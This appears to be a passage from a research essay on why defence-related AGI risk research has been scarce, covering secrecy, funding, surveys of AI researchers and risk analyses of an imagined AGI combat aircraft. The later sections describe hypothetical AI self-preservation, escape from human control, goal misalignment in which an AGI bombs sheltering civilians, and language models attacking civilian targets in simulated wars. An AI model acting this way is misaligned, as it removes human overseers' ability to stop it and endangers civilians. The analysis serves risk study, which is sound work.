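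The review is good evidence that in August 2020 there were few, if any, English-language journal articles about the risks of AGI in defence. Journal articles on AGI risk of any kind were also scarce, so this was partly a shortage in the whole field.

Work on AGI and defence was plausibly scarce in every format. Turchin and Denkenberger's remark suggests this, but the review did not count the other formats. The review cannot show whether research on the risks of autonomous weapons is scarce, because it excluded nearly all such research by design.

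A better count would search for military terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "command and control", then select the works that consider general-purpose AI. It would include reports and conference papers, in at least English, Chinese and Russian. It would still find only published work, so it could not rule out the first of the review's two explanations, that the rest is secret.

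## Is research on defence risk kept confidential?

Some research on defence risk is kept confidential. The Pentagon has ordered risk forecasts from AI companies, and several rules allow it to keep such work from the public. But there is little evidence that secrecy explains why McLean and colleagues found no research on AGI in defence. People working for armed forces were publishing openly on the risks of AI at the time, but they wrote much less about the risks of AGI.

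### What secrecy would predict

If secrecy explains why published risk research on defence is scarce, then the missing studies exist and armed forces restrict access to them. A few should still become public through leaks, lawsuits, audits or declassification. Indirect signs should also exist, such as a contract for a study that was never released.

Confidentiality would also have to explain why risk research on AGI in particular is scarce. If a military publishes on the dangers of narrow AI but not on those of AGI, it either considers AGI more sensitive or has little to say about it.

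Secrecy is unlikely in the nine projects that prompted the suggestion, since most had grants for basic research. Since 1985, American policy has been to leave such research open unless officials have a reason to classify it.

### How a risk study becomes secret

The US government could classify an American laboratory's study of how often an armed drone's software mistakes a bus for a tank. President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, if disclosure could cause damage. The study might show an enemy how to disguise a tank, so risk research can be easier to classify than other work. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they comply.

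Unclassified studies can still be withheld from the public. The government restricts some as "controlled unclassified information", a category that includes technical information with military uses. Pentagon technical reports carry a statement of who may receive them, and only one of the standard statements allows release to everyone. The label alone is not grounds for refusing a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but somebody has to suspect that a report exists before asking for it.

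Export controls affect even people who have never held a security clearance. American rules can treat sharing technical data about weapons with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside an American university. A professor might need a licence to discuss the drone study with a German doctoral student. The rules exempt basic research intended for publication, but it can be hard to judge what qualifies and the penalties are severe, so a cautious university may avoid the subject.

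Many defence contracts also require publication review. A standard Pentagon clause requires contractors to get written approval before releasing unclassified information about their work, with an exception for basic research. An official can refuse, or take so long that the researcher moves on, and readers never learn of the blocked papers.

A company can treat tests of its own model as a commercial secret. Sharing the results with the Pentagon does not make them public, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from disclosure.

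Officials can also take advice in private. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future battlefields and the weapons they may require, with Elon Musk among its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November. They allege that the panel broke the law on federal advisory committees by meeting without public notice or records, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026). The judge has not ruled on that claim. On 23 November she ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel's main task is to recommend weapons and technologies, so its undisclosed work probably concerns capability more than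 risk.

### The Intercept's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified information, business secrets and internal drafts. The Intercept requested the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It asked only for final, signed documents.

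The Intercept received more than 400 pages, but they had large gaps. The government blacked out descriptions of products added to the contracts after 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on how the other companies' models would run on classified networks.

The released pages contain one sign of confidential risk research. All four companies were scheduled to provide "threat ideation exercises" along with the risk forecasts they had promised. The purpose stated in the contracts is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. The pages are contract paperwork, so they do not include the forecasts.

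This partly fits the secrecy explanation. The contracts date from almost five years after McLean and colleagues ran their search, so these forecasts cannot explain what was missing in 2020. The wording refers to "near-term frontier AI models", not AGI. A scheduled exercise may also produce only a workshop and some slides. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the forecasts AI companies have offered so far tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. If the Pentagon's forecasts are similar, they might cover AGI at length but be of little use to anyone testing a drone.

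A request for contracts was also unlikely to turn up a risk study. Asking for the forecasts and exercise reports by name would be a better test. Even if the Pentagon withheld every page, its reply might confirm that the documents existed.

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows that disclosure can depend on accident. If the Pentagon and OpenAI are right that the clause came from a draft, the document should not have been in the release. A Pentagon official said he would look into how it passed review, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

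Secrecy also makes it hard to check what the companies say about their contracts. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which would be a stricter limit than the Pentagon's general terms suggest. The full contract would settle the question, but TechRadar notes that OpenAI has not published it, and the government's copy is heavily redacted. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, argues that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations. If she is right, secret contracts can keep the public from seeing those rules.

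Other attempts to get records have produced less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that supplies generative AI to the military. When a reporter requested the documents, the laboratory sent many pages that were completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. Outsiders can't tell from them whether the work dealt with risk.

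Records can also be deleted after publication. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that public records for roughly $200 million of AI surveillance contracts were deleted. A defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules.

Some material is public but overlooked. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* drew on presentations that Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI had given at an Air Force base. The presentations had become public through a Pentagon contractor without attracting attention. They were sales material rather than risk studies, but they indicated that Microsoft was promoting military uses of OpenAI's technology that OpenAI's terms prohibited at the time.

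Congress can demand information that reporters cannot get. But Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*.

The lawsuits, requests and leaks have produced contracts, presentations and blank pages, but no hidden study of AGI risk. This is only weak evidence against the secrecy explanation, because few of the people requesting records were looking for such a study.

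### What public safety rules leave out

Frontier developers often publish a system card, a safety report on how they tested a model and what they found. A commercial model's card is a poor guide to a government version with different rules. Anthropic also publishes a "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to follow. Reason magazine says that Anthropic has not disclosed the modified constitutions of its government models, which reportedly have looser safeguards. It also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, who considers xAI a bigger problem because it has released "startlingly little documentation" on its models' values.

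Some unpublished safety evidence on the government models almost certainly exists, because the Pentagon runs its own tests on each new version of Claude. Even tests that are little more than a checklist must produce results.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage and document risks, but it does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion covers both companies and governments, whether or not the system has been modified. This wording dates from 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, with the stated aim of simplification.

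The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If Mistral sells the same system to banks and to the French army, the civilian product still has to meet the Act's requirements. A version it built only for the army would be exempt. National security is harder to separate from policing, which the Act does cover. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, warns that this could cause legal uncertainty.

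The Act's explanatory text gives reasons for the exemption in *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One is that a treaty article leaves national security to the member states. Another is that defence policy is subject to public international law. But as the talks in Geneva showed, no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has a convention on AI with similar gaps. SecurityWeek quotes one clause under which governments "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they may choose to, and another that excludes national defence altogether. According to the European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025), the defence exclusion follows from the Council's founding statute, which also leaves out defence. The Commission adds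 that national security work must still respect international human rights law.

These exemptions remove a legal reason to write a risk study, but none of them requires anyone to keep one secret. Even for civilian systems, much of the paperwork under the AI Act goes to regulators and not to the public, so ending the defence exemption might produce more risk research without making much more of it available.

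### What armed forces publish about AI risk

Armed forces have paid for or hosted work on these risks and then released it, which is the best evidence against a general policy of silence. Ilachinski wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) under a Navy contract for CNA, an American research organisation that grew out of naval analysis. The report describes systems that fail when conditions change slightly, make decisions nobody can explain, and can be fooled by an enemy who alters an image too subtly for a person to notice. He warned that AI systems behave in ways nobody can anticipate, "which may have catastrophic consequences on the battlefield". The report was cleared for unlimited public distribution.

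But Ilachinski called AGI "at best, decades off" and thought it might never arrive. He worried that officials already mistook narrow AI for something more general, and he suspected that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns. An analyst with those views had no reason to write either a secret or a public study of AGI in weapons.

Broersma, a major in the Dutch marines writing a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps University, was more receptive to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Underestimated* (2020). He expected machines to surpass people at every task within the century, and complained that policymakers, journalists and his own colleagues paid too little attention to "a safe AI future".

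He built his scenarios for the next decade from three questions: whether China or the United States would lead in AI, how far AI would change military power, and how many jobs it would destroy. Two possible answers to each question gave eight combinations, which he grouped into three future worlds. Most of them contained a risk to international security, especially those in which China led. The thesis is research on AI risk, but mainly on the risk of losing a race rather than of a machine escaping its operators. The university approved it for public release.

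Broersma listed "superintelligence" among the keywords of his student thesis, so the word alone was not enough to make a document secret. The thesis is little evidence of what military planners discuss in classified meetings. Like the 2017 report for IARPA, Broersma's thesis and Ilachinski's paper were public, but in formats that McLean and colleagues excluded.

Outsiders see only the research that reviewers approve for release, which creates a selection effect. A reviewer may approve a general warning that image recognition is fragile but block the results of a test showing which camouflage defeats a particular missile. Armed forces can therefore publish a lot about AI risk in general while keeping the most useful details secret.

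People without clearance can still study some of these risks. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* examines how the Pentagon buys AI and concludes that the Biden administration's rules for managing the risks were inadequate from the start. Outside researchers can find weak rules and missing oversight, but they cannot measure how often a classified system fails.

Some risk studies may be missing because nobody did them. After the July 2025 contracts, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than the Pentagon's timescales allowed. She also pointed out, in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that the Pentagon had halved the office that oversees operational testing of new systems. She is a critic of the programme, but a smaller office with less time will probably do fewer studies.

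### Would a secret AGI programme show?

A programme to build AGI would be much harder to hide than a risk study. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, considered how outsiders might notice such a programme. They argued that AGI research could reach a point where the remaining problems were mostly engineering, so a government could finish much sooner by spending heavily. At their peak, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP, a share that would have been about $80 billion a year in 2020.

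Levin and Maas suggested several signs of such an effort:

- a laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts far more money;
- a government's policies on AI research abruptly become more nationalistic;
- a government puts money into new partnerships with private companies without explaining what it is for;
- rumours persist among researchers.

They saw no credible signs of a secret programme in 2020. They thought an American or Chinese project would probably have caused rumours because AI researchers worked so openly.

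Several of these signs are now publicly visible, which makes them less useful. Levin and Maas noted that no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding in 2020, but frontier developers now raise far more than that. The Pentagon has signed heavily redacted contracts with them. Commercial competition explains most of the funding, and the wish to use existing models explains the contracts. Even at their maximum value, the four July 2025 contracts total only 1% of one year's spending on the effort that Levin and Maas imagined.

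Energy use would probably be the most visible trace. Each 100-megawatt computing centre the Pentagon plans would use about 876 gigawatt-hours a year at full power, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Grid operators would know about it, and satellites could photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, but neither could show whether the computers were training a new model or running an old one. Levin and Maas also point out that a government could spread the computing over many sites or secretly support a private company, whose data centre would attract little suspicion.

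Orders for advanced chips can be traced because few companies supply them, but private developers also buy huge numbers, so a military project's orders might not stand out. Staff may be harder to hide, because colleagues would notice if dozens of leading researchers left their companies and stopped publishing. But a government that relied on a company's existing staff might not need to move anyone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Military work on AGI has never had an open literature of that size, so a lack of publications is much weaker evidence of a secret project.

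The lack of visible traces is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, separate government programme, but weak evidence against one inside a private company. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from it about risk studies, which may need only a few analysts and a secure room.

How much to infer from the lack of leaked risk studies depends on how often such studies leak. Suppose ten secret studies had existed for five years. If each had a 5% chance of leaking in any year, the chance that none would have leaked is about 8% (0.95^50). If the annual chance were 1%, it would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real rate, and the studies might not leak independently of each other, so the lack of leaks is only weak evidence against the existence of a few secret studies.

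The report that the Pentagon's AGI committee must submit to Congress may provide better evidence in its public version. If the public version refers to earlier classified assessments of AGI, that reference would be direct evidence that some of the missing research exists.

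## Do the researchers study capability, or other risks, instead?

McLean and colleagues also suggested that defence research on AGI might not focus on risk. This fits the nine AGI projects that had known military connections in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues found safety work at only three of them, and none of it was about defence. But civilian projects had a similar record, and most of the nine had no military application to assess for risks. It is harder to explain why outside researchers so seldom wrote about AGI in weapons, since they needed neither a grant nor a clearance to do so.

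### How many AGI projects worked on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each project one of four codes, based on what it had published:

- **Active:** the project made dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledged the issue but made no dedicated effort.
- **Dismissive:** it argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the researchers could not tell.

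They applied these codes to the projects of 2017 as well as those of 2020.

| Set of projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, original list | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, enlarged list | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The share of projects that at least acknowledged safety was 38% on the original 2017 list, 39% on the enlarged list and 42% in 2020. Each time, more than half of the projects had unspecified engagement with safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues consider this strong evidence that projects widely neglect safety, but accept that some may have worked on it without saying so.

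A project could count as "active" without a research programme on how an AGI might escape control. Cyc qualified because the website of its partner company, Lucid, said that the software gives logical justifications for its conclusions, which experts can check. Sigma was classed as "unspecified" even though Paul Rosenbloom, who leads it, discussed the possible consequences of superhuman AI in a 2013 interview. He doubted that such AI was possible and said he had no particular expertise.

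### Safety work at the nine projects with military connections

Setting the safety codes against the military ones gives this result for 2020:

| Military connection | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| None known | 15 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 63 |

The three active projects were Cyc, Leabra and LIDA, though the survey calls Leabra "moderate" in one place and "active" in its main entry. Leabra's researchers had published a paper in 2017 with initial ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. A paper from the LIDA group discussed how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program, and the project's leader, Stan Franklin, had worked with ethicists on how an AGI could make correct moral decisions. These studies concern AGI in general and would apply equally to civilian and military systems.

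The nine projects with military connections therefore fit McLean and colleagues' suggestion, but they do not show that military money causes researchers to neglect safety. A third of them at least acknowledged safety, compared with 43% of the other projects. Even if military connections made no difference, there would be a more than 40% chance that nine projects picked at random from the 72 included three or fewer that acknowledged safety. Among active projects only, the share is higher for those with military connections, at 33% compared with 24% for those without.

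Fitzgerald and colleagues identified a cluster of university projects that sought knowledge and were not active on safety. Four American projects in this cluster had military funding: ACT-R, CLARION, Sigma and Soar. Leabra and LIDA were also university projects with military funding, but they worked on safety.

The cluster may exist because of how universities work. Academics often treat AGI as an intellectual problem, so they may see building it as worthwhile in itself and its effects on the world as outside their field. Across the whole survey, four of the 11 projects with purely intellectual goals at least acknowledged safety, compared with 11 of the 20 that aimed purely to benefit humanity. American universities also routinely receive military grants. A laboratory could therefore have military funding and do no safety work without one causing the other.

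Comparing universities only with other universities removes some of this problem. Among the 13 purely academic projects, two of the five with military connections (40%) were active or moderate on safety, as were three of the other eight (38%). Recoding a single project would move the first share by 20 percentage points. The two Chinese projects that gained a military connection between the surveys were "unspecified" on safety in both. A proper test would follow many more laboratories over time, or compare those that won military grants with similar ones that applied and failed.

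### Was there anything to assess?

McLean and colleagues did not consider that there may have been no military AGI application to study. Most of the military connections were grants for basic research, so a project could use military money to work on capability without producing anything an armed force planned to use.

An analyst assessing the risks of the Navy's funding for ACT-R would need to know what task the software would do, who would rely on it and what would happen if it were wrong. The analyst could not learn any of this from a grant to simulate human thinking. They could still speculate about what a simulated mind might do one day, but the result would be a general study of AGI risk, with no particular reason to mention the Navy.

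Cyc and Soar are exceptions, because both had practical military customers. If Cyc's software had wrongly linked someone to a terrorist group, an analyst who trusted it could have put an innocent person under suspicion. Researchers could have studied that risk, but it came from an existing tool.

This explanation fits the people who held the grants well, but it fits everyone else less well. AGI risk researchers regularly write about systems that nobody has built, and every article in the 2021 review was about such systems. Researchers wrote about AGI in smart homes or manufacturing even though it had no real application there.

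A lack of military applications can explain the scarcity of risk studies only until such applications exist. General-purpose models now support military targeting, so risk studies should be appearing. If they are not, the lack of an application cannot have been the main obstacle.

### What AI researchers think of military work

Some people in the field had thought about military AGI. The founders of Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American AGI company, had both served in the military, and they published an article in 2020 on AGI as a possible military technology. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, had expressed concern about military AGI, and the Human Brain Project worried that armed forces might use openly published code harmfully. Fitzgerald and colleagues record all of this, but none of these three was among the nine projects with known military connections.

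One possible reason more researchers did not take up the subject is that they wanted nothing to do with armed forces. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military or intelligence uses of AI and rated their support for other researchers in their country working on them, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

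| Use of AI | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. Most (59%) supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and 9% opposed it. Respondents based in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public in a 2018 survey.

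Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found more favourable attitudes in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. Of those who answered, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

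Only 160 people, or 4%, replied. They resembled the wider group in location, size of employer and type of work, but their opinions may have differed. Aiken and colleagues removed the references to defence and national security from a pilot invitation, and the response rate did not discernibly change, which is some reassurance that the topic did not determine who replied. The team still described its results as a first step.

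The two surveys' findings are more consistent than their headline figures. Zhang and colleagues asked about specific uses, including the one researchers disliked most, while Aiken and colleagues, in the CSET survey, asked about Pentagon funding in general. In both, the answers depended on the use. The CSET respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones, and more willing if the money was only for basic research. Those who were most uneasy mainly worried about how the Pentagon would use the technology.

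These preferences could explain why the 2020 survey of AGI projects found military money going into basic research and few AI specialists working near weapons. Specialists who avoid weapons projects also lack the test data and contact with operators that a good risk study needs.

However, neither survey shows that researchers avoid studying the risks of military AI. A person who would resign rather than build an autonomous weapon might be eager to publish on its dangers. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. About 40% of the CSET respondents said that stronger commitments to safety and privacy would make them more willing to take part in Pentagon projects. A risk research programme with such commitments might therefore attract people whom a weapons contract would put off.

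Military funders were not always hostile to awkward findings either. The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science, helped pay for Zhang and colleagues' survey, and they published its finding that AI researchers distrust the military.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war with Iran and the contracts that brought frontier developers into classified work. More recent studies cover public opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, examines how closely objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions is associated with opposing military AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews earlier surveys. In one from 2015, 71% of respondents preferred that their country fight with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, whereas a 2024 survey in Japan found growing acceptance of autonomous military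 technology and no significant preference for remote control. These two surveys asked different people, so they do not establish a trend, and researchers' opinions may have changed differently from the public's.

### Two fields that grew up apart

Another possible reason for the gap is that researchers who studied global catastrophic risk had little to do with those who studied military AI. Researchers on AGI risk began by asking how people could contain a machine that outsmarts humanity, or give it safe goals. Those who studied autonomous weapons started with machines that armies had or would soon have, and asked whether they could obey the laws of war and who would be responsible for their mistakes. An AGI that controls weapons falls between these subjects. Weapons specialists may find it too speculative, and AGI specialists may see the weapons as a detail.

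Some evidence supports this account. AGI researchers have their own society, journal and conferences, while much of the debate on autonomous weapons takes place among diplomats and lawyers in Geneva. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that some policy communities avoided any association with AGI, citing events that the Obama White House sponsored around its 2016 reports on AI.

The way researchers defined safety may also have kept military questions out of safety research. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave several examples of "AI safety research", none of them military: work on making algorithms easier to interpret, long-term threats to human existence, formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) and policy for spreading the benefits of AI. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers which problems companies and governments should manage carefully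 over the next ten years. The five rated highest were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance. Almost every issue scored about 2.5 out of 3, so the ranking should not carry much weight. Researchers gave competition between the United States and China over AI only 1.8, while the American public gave it 2.5. Zhang and colleagues caution that the question's wording may explain the researchers' low score, since respondents could have thought the risk real but not one that companies and governments could remove by managing it.

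The two literatures were never completely separate. Shulman's 2009 paper and the 2011 survey by Baum and others both dealt with military development of AGI. Michael Horowitz, who has written on autonomous weapons and deterrence, and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI both worked on the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Counting citations between the two literatures would show how separate they were.

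### Should AGI researchers have studied weapons?

The gap may also be deliberate. Someone concerned mainly with AGI can argue that autonomous weapons are a distraction. On this view, such weapons can kill many people, but a misaligned AGI (one with goals that conflict with human interests) could kill everyone, and few people are working to prevent that. Banning autonomous weapons would not make an AGI's goals safe, and a sufficiently capable AGI might do as much harm through computer networks or by manipulating people. Talk of killer robots can also make the whole subject sound like science fiction. Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at Baidu Research, dismissed "fears about AI and killer robots" together.

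Cerenaut Research, an Australian AGI project, made the opposite complaint in 2019, that groups worried about distant threats to human existence were drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing. If both sides assume that attention to one set of risks reduces attention to the other, both can easily neglect a topic that belongs partly to each.

The distraction argument was stronger in 2020, when no armed force was known to be using anything like AGI. It assumes that AGI and weapons are separate problems. If a military builds a general-purpose model into its command system, AGI researchers' questions about goals and containment apply to that system too. But the argument about scarce researchers is still partly right, since a specialist who spends a year on target recognition has a year less to work on controlling AGI.

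Another defence of the gap is that the laws of war already cover these weapons. They require attackers to distinguish between combatants and civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to every weapon, and the Pentagon requires lawyers to review each autonomous weapon before it enters service. If these safeguards are enough, a separate field of risk research would add little.

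This is a reasonable answer to the misuse of a weapon that works as intended. It is a weaker answer to accidents, because a lawyer cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians unless someone has tested it, and that testing is itself risk research. It hardly addresses loss of control, because a rule about when a commander must call off an attack does not help if the weapon does not respond to the command. The Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, wants new rules for autonomous weapons and evidently does not think the present ones are enough.

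### Comparing the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A researcher who disliked military work might also have belonged to a field that ignored it, and the 2021 review might have missed whatever she wrote. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces keep the studies secret | Hidden studies exist, and a few leave traces | Contracts since 2025 order unpublished risk forecasts; no hidden study of AGI from 2020 or earlier has surfaced | Declassified studies, or official references to them |
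| Projects with military money study capability instead of risk | They do less safety work than similar civilian projects | Three of nine were active on safety; academic projects with and without military connections had similar rates | Safety work at the same laboratories before and after a military grant |
| There was no military AGI application to assess | Risk studies appear once armed forces use general-purpose AI | Most connections in 2020 were for basic research; such models now support targeting | A count of risk studies before and after 2025 |
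| AI researchers avoid military subjects | Few AI specialists publish on the risks of weapons, even when they have access and funding | 58% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons; neither survey shows whether they avoid risk research | A new survey that separates building weapons from studying their risks |
| The two research fields grew up apart | They rarely cite each other or share authors | Separate journals, meetings and vocabulary, with some overlap | An analysis of citations and co-authors |
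| AGI researchers judged other risks more important | They know of the subject but give it low priority | The argument is coherent; how many researchers acted on it is unknown | Interviews with researchers and funders about projects they turned down |
| The 2021 review looked in the wrong places | A broader search finds studies from before August 2020 | Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter is one | A new search with military terms, covering reports and conference papers in several languages |
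| The field was too small to cover everything | Other important domains are missing too | The review found 16 articles, none on policing or farming | Whether the gap closes as the number of articles grows |

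## What has research on AGI and language models in combat found?

The team that found no research on AGI in defence later studied an imagined combat aircraft run by an AGI. It concluded that the most critical risks would arise if the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or became too intelligent for people to manage. The team was less worried about poor performance. Other researchers have put existing language models in charge of countries in simulated wars. In one experiment from 2025, all three models tested sometimes attacked civilian targets, and the worst did so in two-thirds of its simulations.

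### An imagined combat aircraft

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) assessed the risks of a future uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Applied Ergonomics*, and its abstract mentions both AGI and risk. A repeat of the 2021 review's search would very probably find it, so the research gap is no longer complete, even under that review's strict rules.

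Two conference papers came first. In October 2022, Salmon and colleagues presented an analysis using one method at a meeting in Atlanta. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) applied three methods to the same kind of aircraft. The same eight people wrote all three publications, so they are evidence of one team's continued work more than of a growing field. The team works in human factors and ergonomics, the study of how people and technology work together, whose usual subjects include control rooms and air traffic control.

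### How to find risks in a system that does not exist

Nobody can inspect an AGI combat aircraft, so the researchers had to invent one in enough detail to analyse. They call the result an "envisioned world". The team described this process most fully in a civilian study, in which McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, imagined an AGI that ran the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They named it MILTON, and worked in three steps:

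1. **Invent the system.** In three online workshops, the researchers decided what MILTON was for: safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. They then worked out which people, machines and infrastructure it would need, from driverless cars to the technicians who would monitor the AGI.
2. **Map it.** Six of them spent two days drawing three networks. One connected the tasks, another connected the people and machines that communicate with each other, and the last showed what information they used.
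3. **Break it.** They broke the links in the first two networks and asked what might go wrong if information did not get through.

One link connected monitoring the roads to managing public relations. If news of a crash did not cross that link, the AGI might keep telling the public that the road was clear, and drivers would head towards the blockage. Another link connected the AGI to its fleet of driverless cars. The researchers used this "broken links" method to identify 363 risks in the road system.

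Salmon and colleagues also used broken links for the combat aircraft, along with a related method called "broken nodes". The broken nodes method starts from a different map, which connects a system's purposes to the values it should respect, the functions it has to perform and the physical objects it uses. The analyst supposes that one item on the map, called a node, has failed and traces the effects through the rest.

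An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose an AGI aircraft is on its way to bomb a warehouse when its commander learns that families are sheltering there. If the analyst breaks the link between the commander and the aircraft, the order to turn back never arrives and the aircraft bombs the families. If the analyst instead breaks the node for "protect civilians", the AGI receives all the information and flies perfectly, but it still destroys the warehouse because none of its remaining goals gives it a reason to stop. Ordinary testing might catch the broken link, but the aircraft with the broken node could pass every test of flying and accuracy.

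### Five categories of risk

Salmon and colleagues sorted the aircraft's risks into five categories:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the AGI does its job badly, for instance by missing a target.
- **Goal alignment:** the AGI achieves a goal at the expense of other things that the system is supposed to value.
- **Super-intelligence:** the AGI becomes so capable that people can no longer manage it.
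- **Over-control:** there is too much control in the system.
- **Enfeeblement:** people become less capable as they come to depend on the AGI. An officer who has not planned a mission for years may be unable to tell whether the AGI's plan is a good one.

The team thought the existing process for designing and approving defence equipment could deal with most of the performance risks. This is plausible, given the tests and reviews that Directive 3000.09 already requires. They said the other four categories would need new controls on the companies that build AGI, inside the AGI itself, and in the wider system of people and organisations around it.

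They also argued that conventional safety management had never encountered goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This is clearly right for super-intelligence but more debatable for goal alignment, because safety managers have long had to deal with people who neglect safety to meet production targets. But a safety manager can question, retrain or dismiss those people, and it is much less clear how to do the equivalent with an AGI.

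McLean and colleagues found that MILTON, the imaginary road system, might remove itself from human control or act to preserve itself. An AGI escaping control is also among the main worries about the aircraft, so this danger seems to come more from the researchers' assumptions about AGI than from anything particular to weapons. Arming such an AGI would change how much harm it could do before anyone stopped it.

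### What the method cannot show

The analysis shows what could follow from a failure, but not how likely that failure is. The researchers assumed that an AGI might become super-intelligent, so finding super-intelligence among the risks is not evidence that it will happen.

The number of risks also depends on how the analysts map the system's tasks. Splitting one task into five creates more links that can break, and probably more risks to count. The road system, with 363 risks, is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than a system with 100. The same people invented each system and looked for its faults, so they may have overlooked the same things in both steps. A second team that included pilots and weapons engineers might design a different aircraft.

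The method still has an advantage over some older ones because broken links can reveal a danger when every component works but the organisation around them does not pass on information. McLean and colleagues compare it with failure mode and effects analysis, which considers how each component might fail by itself. Researchers have also used the underlying maps to study real military command and control and submarine control rooms. They could test the method by predicting an existing weapon's failures from its design and comparing the predictions with its accident record.

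In 2023 a story spread that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to the magazine Undark, Tucker Hamilton, the officer who had told the story, soon clarified that the simulation had never run and was only a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible. His scenario illustrates a goal alignment risk, but it is a mistake to cite it as an experimental result.

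### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can get results from experiments with language models because the models already exist. Earlier researchers had models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers, or replay the two world wars. In 2024 Rivera and others put models in charge of eight countries in simulated crises and scored how far the models escalated. The scores let researchers compare models, but they did not measure whether a particular attack was lawful.

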